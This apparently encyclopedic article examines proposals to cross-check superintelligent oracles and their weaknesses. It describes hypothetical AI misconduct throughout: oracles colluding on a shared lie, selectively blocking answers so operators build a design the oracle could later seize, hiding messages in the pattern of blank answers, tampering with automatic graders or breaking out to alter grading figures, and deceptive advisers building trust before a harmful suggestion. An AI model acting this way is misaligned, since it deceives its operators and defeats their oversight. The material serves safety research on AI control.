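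The other oracle could still pretend that it will give the manipulative answer no matter what, so Armstrong's oracle has to recognise bluffs. Armstrong's oracle would also have a reason to design a successor that doesn't reject deals. And it needs to know which oracle it is, because an oracle that is unsure may choose a policy for all its copies at once. Armstrong suggests telling it which box it is in. One critic objected that a distant superintelligence could simulate the box, the training data and the instruction, so an oracle that learned from data couldn't tell the simulation from the real thing. It is also unclear how designers would train a neural network to reason in this order.

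### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that designers can readily prevent collusion among superintelligent oracles. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish this view.

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and argues that designers can reverse them. Bostrom's arrangement reverses some of them but not others.

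| What makes collusion easier | What Drexler would do instead | Bostrom's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Use many | Leaves the number open |
| A lie that works even if some refuse to join | Make it fail unless everyone joins | Requires every oracle to agree |
| Similar histories and goals | Vary histories and give some systems opposing goals | Varies code and information slightly |
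| Free communication | Allow only a few restricted channels | Allows none |
| Repeated decisions with visible results | Use fixed models that make one-off decisions | Can do this by resetting the oracles |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Withhold strategically useful knowledge | Hides some details, but the oracles infer that others exist |

Drexler's proposal differs most from Bostrom's in giving the systems different roles. Some propose answers and others look for faults in them, so a single critic could expose a lie. A critic whose goal is to find faults has a reason not to collude, which Bostrom's oracles lack. Drexler adds that designers would want most of these features anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers. The systems also don't need a shared clock, and the lack of one would make a joint deception harder to time.

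Bostrom considers the possibility that every superintelligence infers that others exist and looks for a way to collude with them. He replies that each would also infer that some of the others are unlike it, including judges and competitors, and would conclude that joining a deception is risky or hopeless.

When Drexler republished the argument in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities far smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to expect that people can make them defect. Their goals don't have to be similar, since even two AIs that each want the whole universe would rather toss a coin for it than let people switch them off. Yudkowsky thinks exactly opposed goals might give at least one of them a reason to defect, but that nobody can specify goals that precisely with current methods. Another participant answered that any alliance between such AIs would be temporary,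 and that one of them might equally well side with people, especially if some of them partly shared human values.

Other critics raised practical problems. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they share much of the knowledge Drexler wants to withhold. Companies also run them over the internet, where it is hard to restrict communication. Copies of one model might collude because each predicts that the others will reason as it does. Drexler replied that these examples show only that some arrangements would fail, whereas he claims that some would work. That is a fair reply to anyone who says collusion is inevitable. But as one critic noted, people choosing a safety method need to know how likely it is to succeed, which Drexler's argument doesn't establish.

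Under a unanimity rule, each additional oracle is another chance to stop a lie, because a lie passes the comparison only if every oracle tells it. One objection to using many oracles drew an analogy with dictators, who keep their inner circles small because a larger group makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough support for a coup. The analogy is weak here because a coup can succeed without everyone's support.

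Much of the disagreement is about what the oracles would be like. Yudkowsky assumes they have goals reaching well beyond the current question, can model each other well enough to trust a deal, and can divide the gains. Drexler assumes designers can get superhuman answers from very different systems, control what each of them learns, and ask each question as a one-off. Yudkowsky accepts that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones.

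Bostrom's proposal uses general superintelligences, the systems most likely to fit Yudkowsky's assumptions, and gives them only slight differences, whereas Drexler relies on large ones. Isolating the oracles more strictly would do little about that. Different training and opposing goals would probably help more, if the designers could produce them reliably.

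## Acting on agreement and disagreement

Even if the oracles cannot coordinate, the operators have to decide what to do when the answers differ. The mechanism in *Superintelligence* withholds them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) prefer a stricter response, which is to stop the project and investigate. They warn that if the operators merely discard the answers, a lying oracle can choose which questions go unanswered.

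### The power to block

When the rule requires unanimity, any single oracle can suppress an answer by giving a different one. Suppose the operators ask about ten designs for a power station, and one oracle aims to get them to build a design whose control system it could later take over. It answers truthfully about that design and gives false answers about the other nine. The operators receive one true answer, and they may well choose that design because it is the only one they know anything about. Suppressing nine answers out of ten would look suspicious, but the oracle could achieve much the same by suppressing only the answers about the two or three strongest rivals.

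Adding oracles makes it harder for a false answer to get through, but it also gives this veto to more of them.

The pattern of blanks can also carry a message. Each question ends in an answer or a blank, so an oracle that can block any answer controls up to one bit per question, however short the answers are. Over 20 questions, it could send any one of about a million messages. Resetting the oracles and shuffling the questions makes such a message hard to compose, because no oracle has a record of what it has already sent. But an oracle with no memory can still block every power station design that lacks the weakness.

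### What an investigation changes

An invented example shows why the response to disagreement matters. Two oracles answer the same question, and each can tell the truth or tell one particular lie. An oracle gains *L* if both tell the lie, *T* if both tell the truth and *B* if they disagree. It thinks the other will lie with probability *π*. Lying is then worth *πL* + (1 − *π*)*B*, and telling the truth is worth *πB* + (1 − *π*)*T*, so the oracle lies when

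*π*(*L* − *B*) > (1 − *π*)(*T* − *B*).

Suppose *L* is 10 and *T* is 1. If the operators respond to disagreement only by withholding the answer, *B* is 0, and the oracle lies when it thinks the other is more than 9% likely to lie. If they respond with an investigation that lowers each oracle's payoff by 50, *B* is 50 and the threshold rises to 46%.

| Response to disagreement | Cost to the oracles | The oracle lies if *π* is above |
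|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | None | 9% |
| Investigate one case in ten | 5 each, on average | 29% |
| Investigate every case | 50 each | 46% |
| Investigate every case and identify the liar | 50 for the liar only | 84% |

A harsher penalty for both oracles never raises the threshold above 50%, because an oracle that expects the other to lie can avoid the investigation only by lying too. Identifying the liar removes this limit, but the investigators then need a way to find out which answer was false.

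Investigation also discourages selective blocking. If a true answer would lower an oracle's payoff by 5, the oracle prefers a blank that leaves its payoff unchanged. But if the blank would lead to an investigation that lowers its payoff by 50, it prefers to let the true answer through.

Threatening to take an oracle apart can deter it only if its goals extend beyond the current question. An oracle with no such goals loses nothing if the operators later take it apart, though it also has less reason to plot. The threat is mainly useful against oracles that have acquired longer-range goals despite their designers' efforts.

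### False alarms

Honest oracles also disagree, and stopping the project each time would be expensive. The two oracles in the earlier example, with error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.6, disagree on 7.2% of questions, so the project would stop about once every 14 questions. If a lie caused a disagreement on one question in a thousand, only about one disagreement in 73 would be due to a lie. Operators who had investigated 72 false alarms would probably start skipping investigations, and the table shows how quickly that weakens the deterrent.

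The stopping rule also gives designers a reason to make their oracles more alike. If the same pair made independent errors, comparing their answers would catch more mistakes but stop the project two and a half times as often. An organisation under pressure to deliver answers might not accept that many stops.

Repeating a question until the oracles agree would weaken the check, because lying oracles could eventually match by chance. If two lying oracles have a 1% chance of matching on each attempt, they have about a 50% chance of matching at least once in 69 attempts. A better first step is to find out whether the oracles had different evidence. The operators could restore saved copies of both oracles, give them the same documents, and see whether they still disagree. The operators should ideally do this without reading long answers that the mechanism has withheld, because either answer could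 be an attempt to manipulate the reader.

### When two long answers agree

A simple mechanism can check whether two numbers are equal, but it cannot easily check whether two essays on curing a disease recommend the same thing. If it requires identical wording, it will discard nearly every honest answer. Some questions also have several correct answers. Two oracles might name different drugs that both slow the disease, and the stricter rule would trigger an investigation even though neither oracle had made a mistake.

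Loosening the comparison makes it easier for liars to match. If two liars each pick a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, they give the same number 1% of the time. If any two numbers within five of each other count as a match, the liars pass about 11% of the time.

A language model could judge whether two essays have the same meaning, but it would have to read text written by superintelligences, which might persuade or confuse it. Even if it judges correctly, two essays with the same meaning can have different messages hidden in their wording. A safer method would be for the operators to write a list of options and ask each oracle to choose the best by a stated measure. The mechanism could then display its own copy of the chosen option, so that readers never see an oracle's wording. This would make the oracles much less useful, since the best answer may be one that no operator thought to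 list.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Oracles can also agree on an accurate answer that does damage. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected question-answering system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. The answer affects events because people read it, and those events determine whether the system is rewarded. A system that maximises this reward therefore has an incentive to influence events as well as predict them.

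If forecasts of "bankrupt" and "solvent" would each come true once published, both are accurate. Bostrom's argument that oracles will converge on the truth assumes there is only one truth. In this case, the oracles could agree on whichever forecast stands out more or suits them better, and later events would confirm it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a numerical model of a milder case. A company's profit after a public forecast is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have made 6 with no forecast, a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5. Any number of oracles that aim to be right after publication would correctly agree on 10.5.

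Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to avoid such warnings, because acting on them would make them false. Cross-checking doesn't correct this, because every oracle with the same reward has the same reason.

### True answers that do harm

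A true answer can be harmful even if it isn't a forecast. An oracle might correctly name the cheapest way to end a drought without mentioning that it would poison a river, because nobody asked. The other oracles would agree. The operators could also ask about side effects, but they would have to know which ones to ask about or rely on the oracles to understand what people care about.

Operators can also misuse an oracle deliberately. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined someone asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that worked. Cross-checking would make that answer more reliable. If each oracle belonged to a different organisation, each could refuse to submit a dangerous question, but an owner willing to trust a single oracle could bypass the others.

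### Do oracles need goals?

Yudkowsky's essay is also the source of the earlier argument that a superintelligent oracle needs goals to decide how to think. He also explains why people overlook this. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, because they don't notice the work that went into producing their brain, their eyesight and the watch. An AI has to do the equivalent work itself, which may include improving its own code. If its goal of answering questions is badly specified, it might fill the universe with tiny users asking easy questions.

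He objects that "do nothing except answer the programmers' questions as they meant them" is very hard to specify, though he does not claim that an oracle is impossible. Even a spinning hard drive has tiny physical effects outside the room, so no oracle could obey a literal ban on outside effects. He also doubts that an oracle that didn't share human values would warn people when an answer put something they valued at risk.

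One reply is that the search does need a goal, but the goal can be limited to scoring well on the current question. An oracle with only that goal has no reason to create future users. This answers the tiny-users example, provided training produces such an oracle. Another reader of the essay thought the first oracles would more likely be forecasters, which predict their next observations from past ones. That would give designers a simpler target than "answer what we meant", though a forecaster can still make self-fulfilling predictions.

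Another objection in the same discussion is that advice is slow. People have to read it and act on it, so a rival whose AI acts directly could overtake them. Someone replied that if researchers can cooperate on safety at all, they can agree to build only oracles. Cross-checking makes the competitive problem somewhat worse, because extra oracles cost money and each disagreement causes a delay.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

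Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the incentive to manipulate instead of catching its results. Their counterfactual oracle, mentioned earlier, works as follows:

1. The operators ask about something measurable, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, and a random process decides whether to hide it. The authors call hiding it an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. People then read the answer.
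4. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Here *E* is an erasure, *F* is the real price and *o* is the oracle's answer. When *E* happens, the reward can be −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when *o* is the oracle's expectation of *F*. The oracle therefore reports the price it expects if nobody sees its answer. Manipulating readers can't increase its reward, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer.

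In the earlier example, a counterfactual oracle would forecast a profit of 6 instead of 10.5. The published figure would still be wrong, because publication raises the profit to 7.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 imaginary companies of this kind. Its error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for public ones. Ignoring the effect of publication is an advantage for warnings, since people usually want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

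The design works only if someone eventually measures the right answer. For example, asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. Holtman proposes a variant that needs no real erasures, in which the oracle predicts what would happen if its screen were always blank. This oracle must predict a world it never observes, without the examples that real erasures would give it to learn from.

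Critics doubt that the incentive disappears completely. In a discussion called *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one argued that a superintelligence might instead tamper with the automatic grader, and nobody would notice because nobody looks at erased answers. The reply was that a very simple program could do the grading by measuring the distance between the oracle's answer and a figure that the answer could not have influenced.

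Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, defends the basic idea but considers it misleading to call the design safe. A hostile agent could gain control of the reward and use it to influence the oracle's answers. Training might also produce an oracle that pursues something other than its score on the current question. In the discussion that followed, Dai added that an oracle could reduce its error by breaking out and changing the figure used to grade it. To prevent this, training would have to produce an oracle that reasons as if it could not influence the figure, even when it can, which Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent.

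### How a second oracle can undo the safeguard

Using several counterfactual oracles together can bring back self-fulfilling forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to put the same question to a second oracle after the first oracle's answer has been erased. The first oracle might expect them to do so, and would then predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. The operators want a forecast of a world where nobody has read either answer.

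In the profit example, suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle, with the independent 1% erasures described earlier. When one forecast is erased, the other is nearly always still public and affects the profit. If each oracle learns to predict the profit after its own erasures, both settle on about 10.4, although the profit would be 6 with no forecasts. An observer comparing the forecasts would see the same figure from two oracles that have no incentive to manipulate anyone.

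If both erasures always happen together, both oracles forecast 6. Bostrom's rule can protect a single group of oracles in the same way, but only if the mechanism treats an erased answer as a disagreement. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that different organisations could coordinate by using the same random numbers, but this would require every influential oracle to take part. Holtman's variant has the same weakness if people who see a blank screen routinely turn to another oracle.

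### Answers too short to be dangerous

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers the designers believe are safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". People always read the answer, so the oracle can still make a forecast come true by announcing it. The best questions are those whose most accurate answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it.

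This design can handle questions that have no obvious right answer. If the operators want to know which research project to fund, they can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. The reward must cover only one question at a time, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message across several answers that are harmless individually.

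Several low-bandwidth oracles could together produce a message that persuades people to release them. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits but ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second for the rest. Each half is safe by itself, but the combined message may not be. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second.

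Bostrom's arrangement avoids this because each oracle gives the whole answer and the mechanism shows it only once, so two matching five-bit answers convey five bits in total. But a short list of possible answers also makes agreement weaker evidence, for the reason given earlier about yes/no questions. The operators therefore have to trade one protection against the other.

### Questions that people can check

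Bostrom also suggests asking questions whose answers are easy to verify, such as the mathematical ones mentioned earlier. Where this is possible, it is better than cross-checking because it requires only one oracle and exposes a wrong answer even if every oracle made the same mistake or told the same lie.

A check covers only what it tests, so a bridge design can pass every load test in a simulation and still have a flaw that the simulation leaves out. Counterfactual oracles have a related limit, because the automatic grader needs a right answer to compare the oracle's answer with. Neither method helps much with questions such as why a past event happened or whether a design has a flaw that nobody has thought to test for, so these are left to cross-checking.

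The two methods can support each other. When oracles disagree, the operators could ask each one for a verifiable claim that would be true only if its answer were right. This may show which oracle was wrong. In the payoff example, identifying the liar raised the threshold from 46% to 84%. Asking won't help if the only evidence for an answer is as hard to check as the answer itself.

### Practising with chess

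*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to practise with untrustworthy advice. A player receives advice from a much stronger program, which may want the player to win or to lose. The player knows the odds but not which kind of program it has. The researchers would first train a machine as the player, and people could take over later. One useful measurement would be the lowest probability of a friendly adviser at which the player gains from listening, with 40% being worse news than 20%.

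In another version, the player receives several suggestions before each move, most of them from deceptive advisers. This is close to Bostrom's arrangement, except that the player sees the disagreements. A trial could count how often separately trained deceptive advisers recommend the same bad move. A typical chess position has dozens of legal moves, but perhaps only a few bad ones look good enough to fool the player. The argument for cross-checking depends on how likely liars are to give the same answer, and the count would give a rough estimate of that chance for one narrow domain.

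Miller and colleagues also use a simpler game to show when an adviser can earn trust. One door hides a great prize and another a small one, and the player opens two doors, taking advice before each. If the adviser is likely enough to be friendly, a friendly one can prove itself by pointing to the great prize first, since a deceptive adviser would never give that away. This no longer works if a third door hides a trap that does far more harm than the great prize does good, and that works only if the player opens it second. A deceptive adviser will then give up the great prize so that the player trusts its next suggestion. A superintelligent oracle could exploit the spot checks described earlier in the same way.

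Miller and colleagues acknowledge that chess cannot reproduce an oracle that can talk people into acting against their own interests. They worry that developers who learn to outwit a chess program might wrongly conclude that they could handle a superintelligence.
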